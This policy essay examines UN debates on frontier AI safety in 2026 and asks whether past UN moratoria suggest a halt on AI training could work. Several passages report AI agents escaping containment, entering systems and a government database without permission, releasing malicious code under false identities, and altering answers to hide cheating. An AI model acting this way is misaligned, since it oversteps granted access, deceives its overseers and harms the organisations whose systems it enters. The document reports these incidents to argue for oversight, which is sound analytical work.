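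A debate on AI was the main event of South Korea's Security Council presidency in September 2025, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired it. Much of the discussion concerned weapons. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that Lee and David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, wanted formal controls on military AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control or govern AI centrally. Nine months earlier, under President Biden, the United States had itself convened a Council meeting on AI.

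On 31 December 2025, Security Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The statement represented only those four members. The Council held another informal discussion on 2 September 2026, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

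AI has had no permanent place on the Security Council's agenda. Members discussed it in 2024 under a broad heading, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, which is also the title of the meeting's official record (UN Security Council, 2024). South Korea and France later used the same heading. It makes it easy for a president to hold a debate, but doesn't oblige the next president to hold another.

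### Why France called the meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the presidency in September 2026. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave the reasons for the meeting in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). Models built by OpenAI and Anthropic had caused serious accidents that summer, although both companies had promised to secure their systems better. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, versions of Anthropic's Claude that were not supposed to have internet access had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident.

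On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed another case, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

France also had to show that the subject belonged in the Security Council, whose job is international peace. It argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that they could use for harm. The Council acted on a similar worry when it required states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. The argument is weaker for accidents such as the Hugging Face incident, in which no government meant to attack anyone. But an agent that enters another country's government database could cause a diplomatic crisis whatever its developer intended, particularly if the two countries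 were rivals.

The meeting was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that humans lose control of it.

### What the four speakers wanted

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, gave the bluntest warning. He told ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). He called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, which could let regulators stop a developer by refusing its application.

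Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he told the Council. "They can." Each company can slow its own work, but if only one did, its rivals could continue and the danger might change little. A joint slowdown would be more useful, and governments could help by making sure all the companies took part.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. His practical requests, listed in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), included common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other. Altman also argued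 that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", in a speech quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Taken literally, Altman's condition could stop much development, because it is hard to produce strong evidence that a system is safe before anyone has built it. But in Xinhua's account, he did not propose that an international body judge the evidence. If companies judged it themselves, the condition would add little to what they already promise.

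Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that badly managed AI could threaten all of humanity. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for reporting incidents that affect global security. Of the speakers' requests, verification is the most useful for a future pause, because the same methods could help check whether a country had paused.

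Earlier that month, Amodei had gone further outside the Council, urging developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the idea but didn't help work out the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Amodei's requests to the Council, as reported by Xinhua, did not include a slowdown. He may have left it out because the American government was unlikely to support one.

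Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, the company that the agents had attacked. He proposed making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, so that outsiders could study an attack and improve their defences. He also objected to science-fiction imagery and the fear it creates. He worried most about powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries, and he recommended open-source tools as a remedy. That remedy would complicate a pause, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

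### How the permanent members replied

The five permanent members disagreed about who should control AI and, to a lesser extent, how fast it should develop. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, told members that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. He did not ask for a halt, and a government could meet his condition either by slowing development or by improving oversight quickly enough.

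Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to make sure that AI was safe and AI companies were transparent, and to get better at preventing accidents. He thought countries would gain AI's great benefits only once it was regulated.

Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, told the Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause development, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was slightly milder than his speech a year earlier, since he accepted that countries could discuss AI at the UN.

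China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for solidarity and cooperation, and wanted countries to give development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised the Chinese position as support for shared global governance. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But a government can support UN oversight and still want its companies to advance as fast as possible. Fu's emphasis on development suggests that China would resist rules that left it behind the United States.

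Russia agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to choose its own controls. Its deputy ambassador would accept international dialogue if it was inclusive, took place between governments and worked by consensus. The consensus requirement would let Russia block any result, much as it did in the autonomous weapons talks two months later.

The Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution or other text at the meeting. France had convened it as a briefing, where members listen and make speeches but need not reach a decision. Barrot later described the meeting as the first step in an "irreversible" effort to regulate AI. That was premature, because the two countries with the most advanced AI companies had made no commitment there.

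### What leaders told the General Assembly

The Center on International Cooperation reported that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's annual general debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. These numbers show how much attention AI received but don't measure support for any policy. A request for cheaper access to AI would count the same as a warning about losing control of it, and the count also includes Trump's speech, which rejected international governance.

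A few days before the session, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In his farewell address on 22 September, he called for "responsible pacing". *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his warning of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals. Guterres was the most senior official that week to speak of pacing, but the Secretary-General has no power to set a pace. The phrase also does not specify how slow is slow enough or who should decide.

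The same day, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI and promised that the United States would keep racing to lead the field, according to Datoc (2026), *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*. Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for such oversight, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. At least in public, the companies that an agreement would regulate were more willing to accept one than their own government was.

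### One declaration under two names

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) refers to a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. This appears to be the same text, because the date and sponsors match and the call contains the sentence about human control.

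The 22 signatories are individual leaders from 20 countries, according to Finland's announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission. The text was open to new signatures, which may explain the difference.

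The leaders want testing before release, shared incident reports and possibly a new institution. They also want independent evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks, and countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. None of this would require a developer to stop. The leaders ask for "mandatory" testing, but they do not commit to passing laws that require it or decide what should happen to a model that fails. If the new institution convened states because a model had crossed a threshold, they could discuss a halt, but they would still have to agree on it then, possibly in a hurry.

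The signatories extend beyond American allies. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed alongside Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the initiative. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. For Britain and France, this probably does not mean opposition. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of major economies, and France convened the Council meeting a day later.

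France then organised the Paris declaration of 9 November. The leaders of six governments signed it that day, and all of these governments except France had already signed the September call, so the declaration added more companies than new countries. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository of testing tools and results. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, they also committed to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. Each country would therefore keep control of its own regulation.

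Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the official Canadian version of the declaration leaves it out of the same sentence. The difference may only reflect an earlier draft. Verification is still important because a pause would depend on it, whereas governments can share test results without it.

### The American and Chinese arrangement on incidents

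The Center on International Cooperation describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" as one of the main developments of the week. It contrasts the deal with the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's processes, which are open to every country. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, China's president, in New York a few days after the Council meeting.

It is unclear whether the deal requires either government to report an incident or only gives them a way to contact each other. Either way, it covers incidents, and there is no sign that it limits the training of more powerful models. Washington and Beijing could both benefit from knowing quickly that a cyberattack came from a runaway AI agent and not from the other's armed forces, even if both plan to keep competing.

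The deal offers supporters of a pause some encouragement, because it shows that the United States does not object to every international commitment on AI. The United States made the deal with its main rival in the same period in which it rejected governance through the UN. But the deal also gives the two governments less reason to involve the UN, since they can discuss incidents directly. Other countries may want the UN involved because an agent built in California or Beijing can just as easily break into a computer in Canberra.

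### Who would accept a halt?

The table sorts the main positions by the strongest measure each government or official publicly supported in September 2026. Some of these positions are based on short speeches, and governments may be more flexible in private.

| Strongest measure supported | Who supported it |
|---|---|
| A general moratorium on frontier AI | No government |
| A limit on recursive self-improvement | Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief |
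| Development at a pace that oversight can match | Guterres; France |
| Shared testing, standards or incident reports | Signatories of the September call; the United Kingdom supports regulation and company transparency |
| Governance through the UN, with no stated limit on development | China |
| National control | The United States, which also has an incident deal with China; Russia |

No government is known to back a moratorium. A delegation may have asked for one in a little-noticed speech, but no government led a group of states in doing so. Roughly a tenth of the UN's members signed the September call. That is a respectable start for a text on testing and oversight, but counting the signatories as supporters of a pause would be misleading.

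Türk came closest, again from the UN's human rights side. He urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Like a moratorium, his proposal would restrict an activity until a condition is met. It would affect only one line of research, but it could slow companies considerably because they increasingly use AI to build AI. The proposal relies on pressure from governments and needs no decision by a UN body.

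Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, also wants governments to invest in technology that could verify a later agreement between the United States and China. Aguirre suggests that countries bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. This could give the September signatories some power, since Germany, Canada and Australia do not control the leading American companies but are valuable markets for them. Their leaders did not threaten this in the call, and a country that barred companies alone would risk losing access to the best models.

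### Why the veto matters

France could bring AI to the Security Council without American approval because procedural decisions, including what to discuss, need nine votes and no permanent member can veto them. Article 27 of the UN Charter does let permanent members veto substantive decisions, such as a binding halt.

The Council has imposed duties on armed groups and smaller states, which cannot block a resolution. Restricting the United States or China would be harder because either could veto a resolution. Russia, which insists on national control, could also object. None of the three would have to vote in favour, since a permanent member can let a resolution pass by abstaining, but Kratsios gave no hint in his speech that the United States would abstain.

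A country that casts a veto can expect criticism in the General Assembly, which since 2022 has met to debate each one, usually within ten working days. But Trump had already rejected international control in front of the Assembly, so another debate would be unlikely to change American policy.

The veto could also make a halt hard to end, since any permanent member could block a resolution to lift it. If the halt had a fixed term, any of them could block its renewal. Even the Council's formal presidential statements, which are weaker than resolutions, need the agreement of all 15 members.

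Guterres called for responsible pacing with only three months left in office. His term ends at the end of 2026, and his successor can take up the call or drop it. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. Candidates therefore had good reason not to campaign for a halt that Washington opposed.

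## How have earlier UN moratoria and early bans on technologies fared?

UN bodies other than the Security Council could also call for a halt on AI. Since 1969 the General Assembly and several treaty conferences have called for halts to other technologies, mostly in non-binding terms, and some of those halts have lasted. The seven cases here range from deep-sea mining to missile tests in space. The halts that held best covered activities few governments badly wanted to pursue, which is not true of training frontier AI.

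### Two halts at sea

In the 1960s companies became interested in the metal-rich nodules on the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's waters. Developing countries feared that a few industrial powers would take the metals before states had agreed on rules. States had already accepted, as the UN General Assembly (1969) recalled, that any exploitation should benefit mankind as a whole. In December 1969 the Assembly declared that states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting this part of the seabed until an international regime existed.

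The General Assembly adopted the moratorium on seabed mining by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, according to its *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969). The United States, the Soviet Union and most other industrial countries, which were the most able to mine the seabed, voted against it. The text went through the First Committee, 13 years before the Assembly set up UNODA.

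No company has mined the international seabed commercially since then. The resolution is only part of the reason, because mining on land was cheaper and the equipment for mining several kilometres down was unproven. In 1982 states replaced the halt with a permanent system under the UN's law of the sea convention. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, now issues exploration contracts and has spent more than a decade negotiating rules for commercial mining. By mid-2025 nearly 40 governments wanted a new moratorium or pause.

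The United States never joined the convention and has its own seabed mining law. In September 2026 conservation groups sued over the US government's certification of an exploration application from The Metals Company, the first since President Trump took office, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company also wants a commercial mining permit and expected a decision on both by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The 57-year halt may therefore end now that a company thinks mining will be profitable and a major power is willing to license it.

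Driftnets were already in heavy use when states decided to stop them. These nets hang in the open sea and catch whatever swims into them, including dolphins, turtles and seabirds. Some were at least 48 kilometres long, according to the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989). The resolution recommended moratoria on large driftnets on the high seas by 30 June 1992. A region could avoid or lift its moratorium if joint statistical analysis supported conservation measures that would prevent unacceptable harm.

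Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had the largest drift-net fleets. In October 1991 Japan circulated its own draft, which treated the 1989 resolution as a framework for managing fish stocks (UN General Assembly, *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources*, 1991). The United States wanted drift-net fishing to stop. President George H. W. Bush's administration lobbied hard for a moratorium that Greenpeace and other groups had campaigned for, according to Salem Press' *Great Events from History*.

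Japan dropped its opposition to a moratorium on large-scale driftnet fishing in November 1991. The General Assembly then adopted the moratorium without a vote in *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 46/215 on Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing* (1991). Fleets were to halve their driftnet fishing by mid-1992 and stop by the end of that year.

The resolution was not binding, but in 1992 the US Congress added economic pressure by closing American ports to driftnet vessels and threatening their home countries with bans on fish imports. This also put pressure on Taiwan, which was not a UN member. Two years later states acknowledged "substantial progress", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources*. The large legal fleets have not returned, although illegal driftnets still turn up, notably in the north-western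 Indian Ocean.

This is the clearest success of the seven. UNODA had no part in it; the Assembly's Second Committee handled the text, with support from the UN's ocean affairs office.

### Landmines and the treaty route outside consensus bodies

In 1993 states used the First Committee, which UNODA's forerunner supported, to call for a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel landmines "that pose grave dangers to civilian populations" and to ask the Secretary-General to report on progress, according to the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1993). Governments could still make and lay mines. The UN General Assembly's *Moratorium on the export of anti-personnel land-mines* lists the United States and the United Kingdom among its many sponsors, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote. The United States gave up little by sponsoring it, because Congress had already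 stopped American exports in 1992.

States discussed the use of mines at the CCW's first review conference, which opened in Vienna in 1995 and needed two more sessions in 1996, as Goldblat recounts in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*. Because decisions required consensus, the parties could agree only on limits. For example, mines had to be detectable, and those laid outside marked and guarded areas had to disarm themselves after a time.

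Canada then pursued a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. In October 1996 it invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. The organisers wanted only governments that accepted the goal of a ban to take a full part in the negotiations. When those governments met in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for a delay and an exception for mines in Korea, and refused to sign when it got neither. In December, 122 governments signed a treaty that banned the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

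This route was fast because the organisers gave up on universal membership at the start. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out. The treaty still restrained many countries that had made, stored or laid mines. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the international trade in mines almost disappeared, even among countries that had not joined. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions copied the method in 2008.

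Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then showed the danger of leaving major military powers outside the treaty. Russian forces laid mines on a huge scale. In 2024 the United States decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which belongs to the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, and about 160 states remain. The treaty did not protect these five countries from a hostile neighbour that still had the weapon, and states would worry at least as much about an AI agreement that left out a major developer.

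The UN had a smaller role in the treaty than in the 1993 resolution. Canada and its partners ran the negotiations. The Secretary-General keeps the official text, and UNODA helps organise the treaty members' meetings and collects their reports.

### A ban on blinding lasers

The Vienna conference that made slow progress on landmines banned blinding lasers in its first session, on 13 October 1995, according to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, whether that is a weapon's only combat function or one of several. The CCW Review Conference's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (1995) defines blindness as eyesight worse than 20/200 in both eyes. It forbids using or transferring these weapons, but not developing or producing them. It also allows lasers that blind someone as a side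 effect of a lawful military use, such as measuring the range to a target or disabling a gunsight.

The United States made the ban on blinding laser weapons possible. It had allowed lasers on the battlefield for 22 years until senior Clinton administration officials intervened, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). It joined 43 other countries in approving the ban. States that observers had expected to object stayed silent, and the negotiating committee needed only four formal meetings, according to a memo by Stop Killer Robots (2014). The protocol took effect in July 1998, and all five permanent members of the Security Council later joined it.

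No army has openly deployed a weapon of the banned type, although many use "dazzlers", lasers that briefly overwhelm a person's vision. The protocol probably reinforced this restraint, but it is hard to know how much armies wanted blinding lasers, since a soldier can usually achieve more with an ordinary weapon. The danger was real, however, because a Chinese company had offered a blinding laser for sale that year and the US Army had been developing a system that could damage eyes.

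Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the protocol because states acted before the weapon had spread. It is a less useful precedent for a halt on development, which it does not ban.

### Why a cloning treaty failed when everyone opposed cloning babies

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. All UN members agreed that this should be banned, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. But Costa Rica, the United States under George W. Bush, and their allies also wanted to ban research cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos to obtain stem cells but do not implant them. Britain and other countries that allowed this research refused to ban it.

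In November 2003 the Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions, voted 80 to 79 to postpone the treaty. A year later states gave up on it and began work on a declaration. The committee approved a text in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). The full Assembly adopted it in March with 84 votes in favour, only 44% of the UN's 191 members, against 34 opposed and 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005).

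In the declaration, states called for a ban on all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments that saw no such conflict in cloning embryos for research could read this wording as permitting it. Britain said its research would continue, and in 2013 American scientists obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. By then many researchers had moved to a cheaper and less contentious technique, published in 2006 and 2007, that turns ordinary adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells.

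No one has proved the birth of a cloned child. National laws, the high failure rate in animals and the lack of any strong reason to clone a person probably explain this better than the declaration does. The UN's legal office supported the talks, and UNODA was not involved.

A treaty banning only the cloning of babies might well have passed in 2002, but supporters of a wider ban held out and ended up with no binding ban. Campaigners for an AI treaty face a similar choice between a few red lines that nearly every government could accept and a general halt to AI training that many would refuse.

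### Geoengineering and an exit condition that may be impossible to meet

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, for instance by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, invited governments to prevent any geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until it had "an adequate scientific basis" and they had considered its risks. The parties allowed small scientific studies in a controlled setting. The Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* gives the full wording.

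The parties adopted the decision by consensus but only "invited" governments to consider the guidance. Their working definition was very broad, covering any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight, or takes carbon out of the atmosphere, on a large enough scale to affect biodiversity. The United States does not belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention's secretariat asked governments in 2013 and 2015 what they had done to carry out the decision, and "very few Parties" replied, according to a 2016 decision under the convention.

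In 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirmed its moratorium on geoengineering and urged governments to implement it, according to *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) by ETC Group, a campaign organisation. The group counted more than 40 companies that were already carrying out or planning geoengineering in the open sea. Private interest has grown since then. A start-up called Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). Researchers, advocates and funders have also held a closed meeting in Iceland (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026).

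Nobody has tried to cool the whole planet, perhaps more because it is difficult than because of the moratorium. A study described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) found that a rogue actor would be unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature.

Experts still disagree about how the moratorium should end. A May 2026 working paper from the UN Environment Programme concluded that reflecting sunlight was not yet a workable response to climate change, but that continued research under global oversight was prudent. A group of legal scholars and natural scientists rejected this in an article summarised in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). They argue that small tests could not show how the technology would affect the climate, and that a test large enough to show this would create the dangers it was meant to measure.

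If they are right, nobody can safely meet the 2010 condition, and the moratorium amounts to a prohibition. PauseAI's demand for guaranteed safety could have the same effect. AI researchers are somewhat better placed because they can study smaller models, run new ones in isolation and stop a test at any time. But the Hugging Face break-in began during a test, so tests themselves can be dangerous.

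### Missile tests in space

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The test created about 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and endangered the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. Five months later the United States promised not to conduct such tests, and then took the idea to the First Committee, which UNODA supports.

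In December 2022, the General Assembly called on all states to pledge not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). SpaceNews reported that China, Russia, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria voted against, and that India abstained. By October 2023, 37 states had made national pledges. But only China, India, Russia and the United States had ever shown that they could destroy a satellite this way, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*. Of these four countries, whose restraint mattered most, only the United States had made the pledge.

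Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022) noted in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* that the resolution is not legally binding. States can still build anti-satellite missiles and fire them at empty points in space. Russia and China objected that the text did not restrict the weapons themselves. That is a fair criticism from governments that want a wider treaty, but it doesn't justify creating more debris in the meantime.

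No destructive test appears to have followed the resolution, but it is too early to call this halt a success. Such tests were already rare, with one each by China, the United States, India and Russia in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021. If tests happened at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next four years would be e^(−4 × 4/15), or about one in three, even if the resolution had no effect.

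### The seven cases compared

| Case | What states agreed | Vote | Main opponents | Position in 2026 | UN support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed (1969) | No exploitation until an international regime exists | 62–28–28 | United States, Soviet Union, most industrial countries | No commercial mining yet; US permit decision pending | First Committee, before UNODA existed |
| Driftnets (1989, 1991) | No large driftnets on the high seas after 1992 | Without a vote | Japan, until late 1991 | Large legal fleets gone; some illegal fishing | Second Committee and ocean affairs office |
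| Landmines (1993, 1997) | Moratorium on exports, then a full ban by treaty | Exports: without a vote. Treaty: 122 signatures | Treaty: China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out | About 160 parties; five recent withdrawals | UNODA's forerunner for the 1993 text; states led the treaty talks |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | No use or transfer | Consensus | None in the end | No open deployment | UNODA's forerunner |
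| Human cloning (2001–2005) | Non-binding declaration | 84–34–37 | Britain and others that allow research cloning | No treaty; no proven cloned birth | Sixth Committee and legal office |
| Geoengineering (2010) | None that may affect biodiversity until science justifies it | Consensus | None recorded | Sea experiments and private investment; no global deployment | Biodiversity convention's secretariat |
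| Anti-satellite tests (2022) | Call for pledges against destructive missile tests | 155–9–9 | China, Russia | No destructive test apparent | First Committee and UNODA |

UNODA or its forerunner supported the landmine resolution, the laser protocol and the anti-satellite resolution. These did reasonably well, but the driftnet moratorium, which had support from a different office, did better. The landmine treaty also went much further than the resolution after governments took over the work. The choice of office seems to have mattered less than which governments led the campaign and how much they were prepared to do.

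### What made a halt hold?

How well a moratorium or ban fared might have depended on whether the forbidden activity was clearly defined, there were few producers, substitutes were available, violations were easy to detect, and the leading powers consented.

| Case | Clear definition | Few producers | Substitutes | Easy to detect | Leading powers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed | Mostly | Yes | Yes, mines on land | Yes | No |
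| Driftnets | Yes | Yes | Yes, other fishing gear | Mostly | Yes, after pressure |
| Landmines (treaty) | Yes | No | Partly | Use yes, stockpiles no | No |
| Blinding lasers | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes, other weapons | Partly | Yes |
| Human cloning | Scope disputed | No | Only after 2006 | No | No |
| Geoengineering | No | For global cooling, yes | Cutting emissions | Only on a large scale | Partly |
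| Anti-satellite tests | Yes | Yes, four states | Yes, tests without a target | Yes | Only the United States |

A clear definition seems to help. States knew what counted as a destructive missile test or a landmine, whereas the definition in the geoengineering decision was explicitly provisional. But governments disagreed about which kinds of cloning to ban, even though scientists could describe both kinds precisely.

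The number of producers is a weaker guide to whether a ban or moratorium will succeed. About 50 countries had made landmines, and most of them stopped. Negotiations are easier with fewer producers, but each one then has more power to undermine the result, as Russia could by testing another missile.

The availability of substitutes for the banned technology matters more. Driftnet crews could catch fish in other ways, and armies without blinding lasers had plenty of other weapons. The five countries that left the landmine treaty had decided that other defences were no longer enough along their eastern borders. A government that comes to think it has no good substitute may leave an agreement it has kept for decades.

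A ban can hold even when violations are hard to detect, though easy detection helps. Anyone with a good radar can see a cloud of satellite debris, but inspectors would struggle to prove that an army had designed a laser to blind, and the CCW protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors. States have complied with it because they had little to gain from cheating.

The consent of the leading powers made the biggest practical difference in the driftnet and laser cases. If the United States had not threatened to restrict fish imports, Japan and Taiwan might have given up their driftnets more slowly or not at all. The Pentagon's change of policy removed the most important likely opponent of the laser ban. The landmine treaty achieved a lot without such consent, but countries that faced a military threat found it harder to comply with.

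The halt on seabed mining is hard to explain because it lasted more than half a century even though the leading powers refused their consent. The best explanation is low demand. Nobody could make money from the nodules, so nobody had a strong reason to break the halt, and it came under pressure when that changed. Low demand also helps to explain the restraint on blinding lasers and cloned babies. It may matter more than any of the five conditions, and diplomats can do little to create it.

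Seven cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and many explanations would fit the same results. The cases also differ in legal force, and it is easy to score a condition generously after learning how a case turned out. For example, if companies had begun mining the seabed in 1980, the leading powers' refusal would look like the obvious reason for failure. The list also covers only well-known cases and leaves out halts that states proposed and then forgot. Adding nuclear testing or commercial whaling might make detection or consent look more important.

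### A halt on training frontier AI

A handful of mostly American and Chinese companies do most frontier AI training, so it meets the condition on producers better than most of the seven cases. But this advantage may shrink as training becomes more efficient, whereas the number of countries able to shoot down a satellite has grown slowly.

A compute threshold would give states a fairly clear definition, though it tracks a model's capabilities only loosely. The cloning talks suggest that states would disagree more about scope than about measurement. They could easily agree on how to count FLOP and still disagree about whether to exempt medical research, military programmes or poorer countries trying to catch up.

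During a pause, users of AI would have substitutes, but developers would have almost none. A hospital could keep using its existing models, and researchers could build narrow systems for particular diseases. But a company that had promised its investors a more capable general model would have no other way to deliver it. Governments would also worry about losing a military or economic lead, much as Finland and Poland worried about their borders.

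Large data centres, like driftnet fleets, are hard to hide. A driftnet on board shows that a boat is equipped for driftnet fishing, but a company can use the same chips to train a new model or serve existing customers, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

The weakest part of the case for a UN moratorium on AI is getting states to agree. The United States has refused international control, and China supports UN governance but nothing close to a halt. The country with the most economic leverage over driftnet fishing sponsored that moratorium and punished those who ignored it. American control over advanced chips might provide similar leverage over AI, but Washington uses it to stay ahead of China rather than to stop the AI race.

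Demand for AI would also be far higher than demand was in any of the seven cases. The companies and investors who would lose money from a pause are larger and more powerful than the driftnet fleets were, and many governments expect economic growth from the next AI models. On this evidence, a non-binding resolution would probably not stop any developer that wanted to continue.

### Can states halt part of a general technology?

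Sceptics can object to comparing AI with landmines, driftnets and anti-satellite tests. Those are particular products or acts, and most people lost nothing when governments gave them up. AI is a general technology that doctors, teachers, programmers and armies all use, so a halt would cause losses that no earlier moratorium did.

The objection is largely right about benefits. Of the seven cases, cloning is the closest to AI, because research cloning promised medical treatments and governments that valued those treatments refused to give it up. Supporters of an AI pause should expect similar resistance from governments that hope AI will bring new medicines or faster economic growth.

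But general technologies can be restricted. Lasers were already used in surgery, industry and communications in 1995, when states banned one military use without restricting the other uses. International inspectors also check civilian nuclear and chemical plants, in which governments have a large economic interest. Advocates of a pause can add that they would stop only training above a set size and leave existing models alone.

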